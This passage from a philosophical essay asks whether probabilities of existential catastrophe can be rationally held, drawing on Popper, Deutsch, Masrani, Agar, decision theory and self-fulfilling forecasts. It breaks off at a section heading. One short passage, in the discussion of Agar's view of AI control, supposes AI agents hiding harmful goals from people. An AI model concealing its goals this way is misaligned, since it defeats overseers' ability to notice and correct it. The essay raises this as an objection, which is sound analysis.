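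This caveat doesn't exempt existential catastrophe, which depends on what people discover. But by "predict" Popper meant something like working out from a scientific theory what will happen, and a forecaster whose credence in extinction is 10% hasn't claimed to do that. The argument rules her out only if we add the premise that nobody may have a degree of belief about anything they can't work out scientifically, which would also rule out your confidence about the chess game.

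### Deutsch on prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch defends something close to the missing premise. He calls a conclusion about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can know yet. Times Higher Education's review of the book traces prophecy to an inability to imagine future knowledge.

One of Deutsch's examples is the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that our civilisation has no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. Deutsch contrasts this with Russian roulette. A player with one bullet in six chambers doesn't know whether the gun will fire, but he knows all the possible outcomes and, if nobody has tampered with the gun, that his probability of dying is 1/6. The future of civilisation depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet, so Deutsch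 thinks we don't yet know the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities.

But Rees was giving a credence, which doesn't require a known chance like the 1/6. We can divide the ways this century might go into those in which civilisation survives to 2100 and those in which it doesn't, even though nobody can list them all. Every future that nobody has imagined belongs to one group or the other. This division doesn't by itself give us a probability for either group, and certainly not 1/2 for each.

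Deutsch would not accept this reply, because he rejects Bayesianism. *Against Bayesianism*, Walker's introduction to an interview with Deutsch, defines Bayesianism as the doctrine that it is always rational to represent beliefs as probabilities. But if that is his objection, Deutsch's disagreement with Rees has little to do with the distant future. Someone who thinks probabilities should never represent beliefs ought to object just as much to "I'm 80% sure I left my keys in the car".

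Deutsch also thinks that prophecy tends to be pessimistic. We can already see some future problems but not their solutions, which people haven't created yet, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the present will predict that problems will accumulate. The standard example is Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted mass famine in the 1970s. Masrani notes that critics blamed the failure of this prediction on the assumption that the population would keep growing exponentially without any technological or social progress.

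But people fail to foresee dangers as well. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. (H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in a novel of 1914, but Rutherford knew far more physics.)

A forecaster therefore has to adjust in both directions. Suppose she thinks that known dangers would carry a 10% risk this century if nobody learned anything new, and that new knowledge will halve this to 5%. She also gives a 4% probability to a catastrophe from a discovery nobody has thought of. If the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96, or 8.8%, which is below the original 10%. If she puts the second risk at 6%, the total is 10.7%, slightly above it. Merely knowing that future discoveries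 are unpredictable gives her no reason to prefer one total to the other.

In *The Bright Side*, Deutsch presents optimism as a way of explaining failure. He argues that whenever we try to improve something and fail, it is because we didn't know enough in time. He does not claim that things will turn out well. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that nothing except the laws of physics can stop people creating knowledge. Even if all of this is true, humanity could still die out because the knowledge it needed came ten years late. Rees was partly trying to estimate whether that knowledge will come in time.

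### The case against longtermist probabilities

Longtermists hold that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the very distant future. *against longtermism* (Masrani, 2020) uses Popper's and Deutsch's ideas to criticize this view, and Ben Chugg wrote a companion critique that was more about longtermism as a moral ideal. Masrani focuses on a working paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suppose that there will be 10¹⁵ future people and that $1 billion of grants would reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001 percentage points. On these assumptions, a $10,000 donation would reduce that probability by one in ten billion, saving an expected 100,000 lives. The same money spent on preventing malaria saves about three.

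Masrani complains that the figure of three lives comes from careful measurement and the figure of 100,000 from made-up numbers, yet the calculation treats them alike. This is a good complaint, and anyone who publishes such a comparison should say which figures are based on data. But Masrani goes further and argues that probabilities of this kind are meaningless.

Someone in the year 1200, he says, couldn't have given even a low credence to the invention of the internet, because they couldn't have had the thought. That is surely true of the internet, but later in the thirteenth century the friar Roger Bacon wrote about ships without rowers, carriages without animals and machines in which a man could fly. He could think about what a machine would do without knowing how it would work. "Humanity goes extinct by 2100" is even easier to think of, since it doesn't mention any technology.

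Masrani also argues that there are infinitely many possible futures, which leaves the probability of any group of them undefined. In an endless row of alternating white and black balls, where the black ones stand for futures in which we go extinct, half the balls seem to be black. If we rearrange the same balls so that two black ones follow every white one, two thirds seem to be black. No order is the right one, so he concludes that the probability of extinction has no meaning.

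Masrani thinks there are infinitely many possible futures because somebody might shout "1", or "2", or "3", and so on for ever. His argument shows that you can't find a probability by counting infinitely many futures, but forecasters don't find theirs that way. The argument would also rule out tomorrow's weather forecast, since somebody might shout a number tomorrow morning. Masrani says in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* that by far the most common reply was that his argument "proves too much".

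Masrani's later argument about laws and trends is better. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had replied that forecasting AI and forecasting the climate differ only in degree. Masrani answers that climate scientists and astronomers use physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasters use trends, which can stop. Astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because gravity will still work. But if a child grows one foot in her first year and two feet in her second, it would be silly to extrapolate that growth to age fifty.

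*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, cites a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which found that attacks become rarer in a regular way as the number of deaths rises. Extending that trend line until the death toll includes everyone on Earth gives a probability of extinction by terrorism of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude, and the line has to continue for another seven. If it curved down very slightly, the probability could be 1,000 times smaller.

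Still, the distinction between laws and trends doesn't separate climate forecasts from AI forecasts as neatly as Masrani suggests. The temperature in 2100 depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit and what they invent to deal with it, and physical laws don't determine either. He partly concedes this later in the essay, where he draws on the forecaster Nate Silver to argue that many climate predictions for eighty or a hundred years ahead are basically meaningless.

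Masrani's example of a "completely nonsensical" prediction is that within 50 years we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Calling this nonsensical is hard to reconcile with his late 2023 argument against Brett Hall, a populariser of Deutsch's ideas, who had claimed that all predictions involving people are prophecies. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani pointed out that such predictions can't all be false. If "my landlord will get upset when I stop paying rent" is false, then "he won't get upset" is true. He defended predictions of specific events, at specific times and under specific conditions, because people can check them afterwards.

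The prediction "AGI within 50 years" has a date, and people will be able to check it once somebody defines AGI precisely. It states no conditions, but a forecaster could add some. Either the prediction or its denial must be true, so a credence of 60% seems no more nonsensical than certainty either way.

### How forecasts of AI progress have done

AI research is a good test of step 2 because progress in AI is a growth of knowledge. If nobody could have reasonable credences about that progress, forecasters should predict it no better than chance.

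In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four tests by June 2022. On competition mathematics problems, where the best score was then about 7%, they expected about 13% and the result was 50%. On a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. Two of the four results fell outside the ranges the forecasters were 90% sure of. The high mathematics score came from Google researchers who had found a better way to train and use a language model for such problems, a method the forecasters hadn't foreseen, much as Popper would have expected.

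Forecasters made a similar error in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026, the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress.

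These forecasters were right that AI would improve, but they repeatedly expected it to improve too slowly. Their errors were bad for anyone who trusted the forecasts, but they don't look like random guessing. A forecaster who learns about errors that keep going in one direction can correct for them, though the trend may change just as she makes the correction.

Some narrower forecasts did very well. Before OpenAI's researchers finished training GPT-4, they accurately forecast how well it would predict text, using results from models trained with a tiny fraction of the computation. They had foreseen a property of a model that didn't exist yet, but they couldn't have worked out from that forecast everything GPT-4 would be able to do, let alone what people would use it for.

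### Agar's rational expectation

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) makes a hopeful forecast about knowledge that nobody has yet. He is replying to Nick Bostrom, who wanted people to delay human-level AI until somebody had solved the control problem of how to control what a superintelligence would do. Agar accepts that nobody has solved it, but he thinks it is rational to expect that somebody will.

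Agar compares the control problem with making better batteries for electric cars. In 2015 the best car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody could say exactly how to build a battery that would take a car more than 600, but designers only had to continue the kind of work they were already doing. Agar was right about this, since in 2021 American regulators rated a car at 520 miles, or about 837 kilometres. By contrast, nobody has reason to expect a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the Cretaceous, because no existing technology is leading towards time travel, and it would be odd to prepare for one.

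Agar groups the control problem with the batteries because he expects AI systems to become capable of acting in the world only gradually. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it could not have planned a trip to Christchurch. If early AI agents are clumsy, he argues, people will notice their harmful goals and rewrite the code, as parents correct a child. He expects that a variety of AI agents will later restrain one another. He thinks Bostrom has shown that we could do little *if* a superintelligence tried to wipe us out, but not that one is likely to try. He concludes that the risk is low but not zero, and that the benefits of AI justify it.

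Agar's conclusion looks like prophecy by Deutsch's definition, because it depends on a solution that nobody has created and he supports it with trends. So anyone who uses Popper's argument to dismiss Rees's even odds must also dismiss Agar's claim that the risk is low.

Without the ban on prophecy, Agar's view is a forecast like any other, and its weak point is the comparison with batteries. Engineers can measure a car's range in kilometres, and they had years of steady improvement to extrapolate from. There is no agreed scale for how controllable an AI system is, and people who make AI more capable may not make it equally controllable. One of Steinhardt's four tests measured how accurately image classifiers label pictures altered to fool them. Progress on this test was a little slower than the forecasters expected, while progress in mathematics was far faster. This is only one test over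 one year, but the result counts against Agar's view.

A battery that arrives later than predicted is also only an inconvenience, whereas Agar's argument depends on researchers solving the control problem before a mistake becomes irreversible. He expects them to succeed because he thinks they will have plenty of second chances. They would have fewer than he supposes if AI agents learned to hide harmful goals while people still thought the agents were clumsy.

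### How far ahead forecasters can see

Unforeseen discoveries make long-range forecasts less reliable than short-range ones. Suppose a forecaster is relying on a trend, and each year there is a 10% chance that some discovery breaks it. The trend then has a 73% chance of lasting three years, a 35% chance of lasting ten and about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty. She can mostly follow the trend when forecasting the next year or two. A forecast fifty years ahead depends almost entirely on her guesses about what happens after the trend breaks, so she should give a much wider range.

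People's estimates of extinction risk are unstable even without new discoveries. titotal reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity goes extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute told people from the same sample the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

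titotal believes that estimates of existential risk are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. For members of the public answering without preparation, that seems right. But it doesn't follow that they would do better to have no credence at all, since they may still have to vote on whether to pay for defences against an engineered pandemic.

Popper's argument is most damaging to claims about what happens long after this century. Masrani points out that when Greaves and MacAskill revised their paper, they replaced their estimate of 10¹⁵ future people with six scenarios ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵. Which scenario is closest depends on whether our descendants spread through the galaxy and whether life can be digital, and therefore on discoveries that people might make over millions of years. Someone forecasting extinction by 2100 has to allow for about 75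 years of discoveries, and someone forecasting what an AI company will do next year has to allow for only a few months of them.

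## Whether people can forecast what they are still deciding

Unlike an outsider, a chief executive who forecasts what her AI company will do next year is partly predicting her own decisions, and many philosophers think there is something wrong with that. Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), imagines asking a friend what he will do with a windfall. The friend says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only predicting what anyone who knows him would predict. White calls this a kind of bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for treating your own choices as if they were not yours to make.

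The friend's prediction may well be accurate, but it is odd because he could still put the money in the bank. Some philosophers go further and hold that nobody can rationally assign a probability to choosing an option while they are still deciding. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977, and the American philosopher Isaac Levi gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, people cannot forecast a decision while they are making it.

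In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that you can't be certain which option you will choose while you are still deciding. The strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi defended, is that you can't assign any probability to your choice, so you can't be 70% confident that you will order the red wine while you are still choosing from the wine list. Levi applied this only to the choice you are making now. He thought you could predict what you will choose next month the same way you predict other people's choices.

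### Betting on yourself

Spohn's main argument relies on a common way of measuring credences. If you would pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, you are 30% confident of rain. For small sums, only the ratio of price to payout should matter, so you should be just as willing to pay 3 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents.

Suppose Nora is deciding whether to go to a party, and staying at home is worth 50 cents more to her than going. Somebody offers her a ticket that costs 30 cents and pays $1 if she goes. If she buys it and goes, she makes 70 cents on the ticket, which more than makes up for the 50 cents she loses by going out. So she should buy the ticket and go, though she may not have intended to go until she saw the ticket.

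| Price | Payout if she goes | Price ÷ payout | Gain if she goes | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.03 | $0.10 | 0.3 | $0.07 | No |
| $0.30 | $1.00 | 0.3 | $0.70 | Yes |
| $9.00 | $10.00 | 0.9 | $1.00 | Yes |

Nora is offered tickets that pay out if she goes to a party. She turns down one priced at 0.3 of its payout and buys another priced at 0.9, because she cares only whether she would gain more than 50 cents. Her choices show that she can go to the party and how much she must gain to go, but not how likely she thought she was to go. Spohn concluded that she has no credence about whether she will go.

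Rabinowicz points out that Nora might buy the 30-cent ticket and then stay home from the party, which would leave her with 50 − 30 = 20 cents. If *q* is the probability that she goes after buying the ticket, the purchase is worth 0.7*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), or 0.2 + 0.5*q*. Staying home without a ticket is worth 0.5, so she should buy only if *q* is above 0.6. She therefore needs a credence about her own conduct to decide whether to bet on it. Spohn could avoid this by assuming that she is certain to go once she has the ticket, but he would then be giving up the weak thesis.

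A more careful version of the argument is that merely offering Nora the ticket makes her more likely to go, so no bet can measure how confident she was before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts this but concludes only that bets are a poor way to measure such credences. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) gives an example that involves no choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake trying. It doesn't follow that he has no credence about falling asleep on an ordinary night.

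Rabinowicz also designed a deal that could, in principle, reveal Nora's credence. She has to accept or refuse a price for a $1 ticket before she knows whether she will be buying it or selling it. If she is 20% confident that she will go to the party, she should refuse a price of 30 cents, because she would expect to lose 10 cents as a buyer. She should also refuse 10 cents, because she would expect to lose 10 cents as a seller. Only a price of 20 cents avoids an expected loss in both roles. Because she has no idea which role she will have, the deal gives her no new reason to go or to stay. Rabinowicz admits that people are almost never this ignorant about which side of a bet they will be on, so nobody could use the deal as a practical test.

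### Whether a credence would get in the way

Levi also argued that credences about your own options would make the rules of rational choice pointless. Those rules should sometimes exclude an option that is open to you. But Levi argued that if you had such credences, you would have to be certain that you will choose rationally, and therefore certain that you won't take an inferior option. He also held that an option isn't open to you if you are certain you won't take it. Only the best options would then be open to you, and the rules would not exclude any of them.

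Hájek finds several gaps in this argument. Rational people have evidence that they sometimes act irrationally, so they shouldn't be certain that they won't. Even someone who was certain might still need to deliberate to work out which option is best. You can also be certain that you won't do something you are able to do. In Hájek's imaginary restaurant, you can order wine or a shot of petrol. You know you won't order the petrol, but the waiter would bring it if you did.

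Spohn also had a simpler argument, that these credences are useless because you choose the act you like most, however likely you were to choose it. The philosopher James Joyce accepts part of this. In a reply to Levi, which Amanda Askell quotes in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), he says it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". You compare two options by what would probably happen if you took each of them, and how likely you are to take them doesn't affect the comparison.

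But someone can have a credence about what they will choose without using it to compare their options. Joyce (2007) argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that people who are deliberating create their own evidence about what they will do. Nora's friends can only judge whether she will turn up by how often she has in the past. Once she has made up her mind, she has better evidence than they do.

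These credences may even be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that you can save time by not thinking hard about options you are very unlikely to choose. They also help explain why people waver in cases like "Death in Damascus", in which Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for you there. The more you lean towards Damascus, the more likely it seems that Death is in Damascus, so you start to lean towards Aleppo, which then makes it seem more likely that Death is in Aleppo.

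### Deciding what to say you will do

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the thesis that Hájek calls DARC ("Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences") against his criticism. Hájek objected that your credences would have to vanish when you started deliberating and reappear when you stopped. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are ordinary. Suppose that Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch and is now thinking it over. A constable who reported that she is 75% sure would mislead his superiors, because she has suspended her earlier opinion and not yet formed a new one.

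Liu and Price's deeper argument concerns what philosophers call transparency. If somebody asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examining your own mind. Similarly, if they ask what you are about to do, you think about what you have most reason to do. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a bed and breakfast asking a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. The guest answers the first question by placing an order and the second by making a forecast. But if she asks whether he expects to order toast today, he can answer only by deciding whether to have it.

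Hájek raises a problem for this view. Suppose you read a file about an anonymous person who faces a decision, form an opinion about what they will do, and then discover that the person is you. It would be strange if your opinion disappeared just as you gained information. Liu and Price answer that you can now know what the person will do by deciding, and that while you are deciding, this way of knowing displaces the onlooker's.

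*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* concedes that Nora has a credence if she remembers how confident she was before she started deliberating and we choose to call that memory a credence. The paper argues that Joyce's quarrel with Levi is largely about the meaning of words such as "intention" and "prediction". Katia Vavova, commenting on Hájek, describes the thesis as a ban on *taking into account* predictions of your own choice. That is a different and more plausible claim than saying that you have no credence.

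The strong thesis, that people can't have credences about a choice they are still making, looks weak. Bets measure these credences badly, but they also badly measure a person's credence that they will fall asleep, and people can still have that credence. Joyce agrees with Levi's side that a forecast of your own choice is no reason to make it, and this point is worth keeping. The two sides still disagree about whether a half-formed intention counts as a credence, but the answer matters very little for forecasting.

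### How much of the outcome is up to you

It is still worth asking how much damage the strong thesis would do to forecasts of existential catastrophe if it were true. Rabinowicz notes that it would spread from your own options to every event whose probability depends on them. Suppose a chief executive thinks the probability of catastrophe is 12% if her company releases its new AI system and 4% if it doesn't. She tells a journalist that her p(doom) is 10%. The journalist can then work out how likely she thinks the release is:

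P(release) = (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.12 − 0.04) = 0.75

If Spohn and Levi are right, she can't have this credence while deciding, so she can't have the 10% estimate either. Even if they are wrong, 10% would be a strange answer, since she could lower it to 4% by deciding not to release the system. It would be more helpful to give the risk if she releases it and the risk if she doesn't, and say which she intends to do.

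A campaigner might think the probability of catastrophe is 10% if she spends her career on the problem and 10.001% if she doesn't. Even if she can't have a credence about which career she will choose, her probability of catastrophe has to lie between those two figures, so she can say "10%". For an observer whose actions make no difference, the two figures are the same. The thesis is therefore a problem for forecasting only to the extent that the forecaster controls the outcome.

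One critic of the term "p(doom)" asks for the probability that you will say the word "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. An eavesdropper could sensibly estimate it, but you can simply decide. The critic's point is that you can be right about the future either by finding out what will happen or by having the power to settle it and using that power. People who argue about p(doom) often talk about the fate of the world only in the first way, and may forget that they have some of this power themselves.

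You can still give a probability that you will say "Zimbabwe". If you are alone at your desk and have no reason to say the word, the probability is close to zero, and that figure already takes your plans into account. The critic accepts this but says the figure is low because of a choice you have made. That's true, and whether you say the word is almost entirely up to you. Existential catastrophe depends far less on one person's choices. Another participant in the debate guessed that the gap between his best and worst conduct would move his own p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points.

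The same p(doom) can also mean different things to a citizen and to a president. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a short post on an online forum, gives a figure of about 80% and attributes most of the other 20% to the possibility that the US government will stop anyone on the planet from creating superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. For a citizen, that is a forecast of what somebody else will do. A president who shared these views would have to decide whether the government should attempt this, and shouldn't quote the 80% as though the decision were someone else's.

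### People who reason alike

Some people think the campaigner underestimates her influence because thousands of others are weighing similar considerations and will probably reach the same conclusion if they reason as she does.

The clearest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma against your own clone. Two players each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A perfect clone in the same situation will do whatever you do. Max Harms, who works on AI safety, includes "all agents should cooperate with their clone" in a list of claims he hopes are uncontroversial.

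It is more controversial than he hopes. Causal decision theorists say you should choose according to what your choice would cause. Your choice doesn't affect your clone's, so most of them would tell you to betray your clone. Evidential decision theorists would tell you to cooperate, because cooperating is strong evidence that your clone is cooperating too.

Even if the evidential view is correct, real people, unlike clones, do not always make the same choice. Suppose there are 1,000 other people like the campaigner, each of whom would reduce the probability of catastrophe by the same 0.001 percentage points by joining in. If they were all certain to choose as she does, her decision would correspond to a difference of about 1 percentage point. But if her joining is only weak evidence about the others, and raises her credence that each will join from 50% to 51%, she should expect 10 more people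 to join. They would reduce the probability by 0.01 points, and her own work would reduce it by another 0.001. The total of 0.011 points is eleven times her own effect but still very small.

The people whose decisions resemble hers probably already share her worries. Her reasoning is weak evidence about a chief executive who has different information, different incentives and a low opinion of campaigners. So this argument is strongest for actions that many ordinary people can take, such as voting or joining a protest, and weakest for the decisions of a few powerful people.

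If the strong thesis were true, people would also lack credences about the choices of others they expect to reason as they do. Hájek points out that if you can't have a credence about your own choice, and you believe your twin will choose whatever you choose, you can't have one about your twin's choice either. If the campaigner had 1,000 perfect copies, the bottom of the forecast range would stay at 10% and the top would rise from 10.001% to about 11%, which is still fairly precise.

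### Who "we" are

Critics of p(doom) often say that the outcome depends on what *we* choose, and that humanity could simply refuse to build dangerous AI. If everybody refused, nobody would build it, but nobody can make that choice for everyone. If a fire breaks out in a crowded theatre, everyone may be able to escape if they all walk out calmly. A person in the back row can walk, shout advice or hold a door open, but she can't choose for the others. To decide what to do, she has to estimate what they will do.

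Humanity has no meeting at which it deliberates about its future, whether or not a whole society can count as an agent. Parliaments and treaty conferences do deliberate, and their members can sensibly ask what to do instead of what will happen. A delegate who spends a conference calculating the odds that it will fail is neglecting her job, but she still has to guess whether the other delegations will accept an offer before she makes it.

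Organisations can also have different people do the deciding and the predicting. A company's board might be deciding whether to release a system while its analysts estimate a 70% chance that the board will approve it. Hájek thinks the strong thesis is especially implausible for groups. Liu and Price might answer that the analysts are more like onlookers because they aren't responsible for the decision, just as a phone that predicted your breakfast order would not be part of you. On either view, the company can have a useful forecast of its own behaviour, so long as the forecast isn't the directors' reason for voting to release the system.

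### Leaders who forecast their own conduct

Immanuel Kant saw how convenient it could be for people in power to forecast events they influence. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he asked how anyone could know the future course of history in advance. He answered that it is possible if the prophet himself brings about the events he foretells. He complained about politicians who say we must take people as they are, when the politicians have made them that way by governing unjustly. He also mocked clergymen who predicted the decline of religion while doing what would cause it.

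Kant's prophets bring about the future they predict mainly through what they do, though announcing a forecast can also have effects. A modern example would be a chief executive who says somebody is bound to build dangerous AI while her own company is building it. She may be right that her rivals would go ahead without her. To show that, she would have to say how likely they are to do so if her company stops, and she couldn't use her own plans as evidence.

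Kant thought some forecasts of human conduct were legitimate. In the same essay, he predicted that humanity would keep improving morally. His evidence was that people across Europe had openly sympathised with the French Revolution, although they had nothing to gain from it and could get into trouble for doing so.

The philosopher Berislav Marušić defends a more hopeful way to forecast your own conduct. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), he considers people who promise or resolve to do something difficult, such as giving up smoking. A smoker who knows that most attempts fail seems to ignore the evidence if she believes she will succeed, but her resolution seems insincere if she doesn't believe it. Marušić argues that she may believe she will succeed if quitting is up to her and she has good enough reasons to do it. The failure rate is evidence of how hard quitting will be, but it doesn't settle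 whether she will quit.

This sounds like wishful thinking, but Marušić replies that wishful thinkers are optimistic about things that are not up to them. Suppose a runner has a 50% chance of winning a marathon place in a lottery, and 80% of people with her record complete the training. An onlooker should put her chance of running the race at 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. If Marušić is right and the training is up to her, she may conclude that she will complete it and put the chance at 50%. Her resolve doesn't justify a higher estimate, because she doesn't control the lottery.

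There is a danger in letting leaders reason like this about catastrophic risks. A chief executive who sincerely resolves to be careful might stop preparing for the possibility that she won't be. Someone who has resolved to quit smoking would still be wise to throw out her cigarettes, which requires taking seriously the evidence that she might relapse.

The difference between the leader's forecast and the onlooker's also shrinks when an outcome depends on many people. Suppose five companies must all keep a safety promise to prevent a catastrophe, and companies with similar records keep such promises 80% of the time. If they act independently, an onlooker should put the probability that all five keep it at 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A chief executive who is certain her own company will keep it would put the probability at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. She is a little more optimistic because she trusts herself,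 as Marušić permits, but she should still expect at least one of the other companies to break the promise.

### Professor Procrastinate

If you expect to let yourself down later, you also have to decide whether that changes what you ought to do now. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the standard example in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, whereas if he declines, the editor will find someone less suitable who will finish it.

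Possibilists say that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say that he ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if he accepted. Actualists agree that he ought to *accept and write*, since he could do both, but deny that he therefore ought to accept.

Both views have uncomfortable implications. Possibilists say he should do something he knows will leave the editor with no review. Actualists seem to let him use his own laziness as an excuse. By actualist reasoning, a company could say it ought not to promise to slow down because it would break the promise.

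If the professor is unsure whether he would write the review, an actualist can calculate whether he should accept. Suppose his review would be worth 10, somebody else's 6, and no review 0. If the probability that he writes it after accepting is *p*, then accepting is worth 10*p* and declining is worth 6, so he should accept only if *p* is above 0.6. Levi could allow him this credence, because writing the review is a future choice, not the one he is making now.

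How confident people need to be that they will follow through on a plan depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose a company plans to build a dangerous AI system and shut it down if it fails a safety test. Building it and obeying the test is worth 10, not building it is worth 6, and building it and ignoring a failed test is worth −100. Assume for simplicity that the system will fail the test. The expected value of building it is then 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the company obeys the test. This exceeds 6 only if *p* is above 106/110, or about 96%.

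A possibilist could object that the company should resolve to obey the test, and Marušić might allow its chief executive to believe that it will obey. But she may have left by the time the results arrive, and she can't make resolutions for her successor. She could make the company more likely to obey by giving the power to shut the system down to somebody who would lose nothing by using it.

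## Forecasts that change what they forecast

An outsider with no vote on a company's decision may still affect it by publishing a forecast that the company reads. Forecasts of nature don't have this problem. As Levmore (2026) notes in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, icebergs do not respond to a captain's warning. For about a century, some scholars have suspected that people's responses to forecasts make it impossible to publish correct ones about human affairs.

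The sociologist Robert Merton gave the problem its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief come true. In his main example, set in 1932, a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. He also described two countries that believe war is inevitable and keep arming against each other until that belief helps cause one. In a footnote, he mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that fails because people react to it. Most people now call this a self-defeating forecast. They also use "self-fulfilling" more loosely than Merton did, for any forecast whose publication makes the event more likely, even if the bank was already shaky.

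Merton worried that events would seem to vindicate people who had been wrong. White trade unionists in America kept black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. Exclusion left many black workers with few ways to get a job except by breaking strikes, which seemed to prove the unionists right. As evidence that exclusion was the cause, Merton noted that black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had begun to admit black members. King and Mertens (2023) make the related point that a long run of true predictions makes us reluctant to find fault with the forecaster. If people act on the predictions, the forecaster may have helped bring about some of the outcomes.

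### When a public forecast can still be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Two papers answered him in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections. Simon considered voters who join the side that polls show winning and voters who rally to the losing side. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all concluded that a forecaster can allow for people's reaction in advance.

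Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster publishes, and let *f*(*p*) be the true probability of the event once people have reacted to *p*. Her forecast is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Such a number is called a fixed point. ("True probability" can mean the credence of somebody who knows how people will react, so the argument doesn't need objective chances.)

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain Simon's proof with a drawing. The published probability runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom of a square, and the true probability runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal. A curve for *f* drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the diagonal, and wherever it does, there is a correct forecast. The proof only requires *f* to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast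 never causes a sudden jump in the risk.

Suppose that the risk of a catastrophe is 40% if the forecaster publishes 0%, and that each percentage point she adds to her forecast scares people into precautions that remove 0.3 points of risk. If she publishes *p*, the actual risk is *f*(*p*) = 0.4 − 0.3*p*. Publishing 40% lowers the risk to 28%, so her forecast is too high. The correct forecast satisfies *p* = 0.4 − 0.3*p*, so *p* = 0.4/1.3, or about 31%. In principle, this also deals with Nielsen's persuasion paradox. A convincing warning makes people safer, but the forecaster can publish the risk that remains after they have heard it.

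Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability of a war, and both sides arm themselves when they hear that war is likely. The risk is 10% if she publishes 0%, and each percentage point she adds to the forecast adds 0.6 points of risk, so publishing *p* makes the risk *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.6*p*. The fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting risk, is 0.1/0.4 = 25%. If saying nothing has the same effect as publishing 0%, publishing this forecast raises the risk from 10% to 25%, so she has a strong moral reason to keep quiet even though her forecast is accurate.

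Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose that the government will ban a dangerous technology if the published risk reaches 20%, and that the ban would cut the true risk from 40% to 5%. A forecast below 20% would be too low, because without the ban the risk stays at 40%, and a forecast of 20% or more would be too high, because the ban would cut the risk to 5%.

This case, which looks like the critic's best, depends on the forecaster knowing exactly where the government's threshold is. Suppose instead that she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%. As her published forecast rises through that range, the probability of a ban rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so her credence in a catastrophe falls smoothly from 40% to 5%. At about 21%, her credence equals the published forecast, so her uncertainty about the threshold allows her to publish an honest figure.

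### What the forecaster has to know

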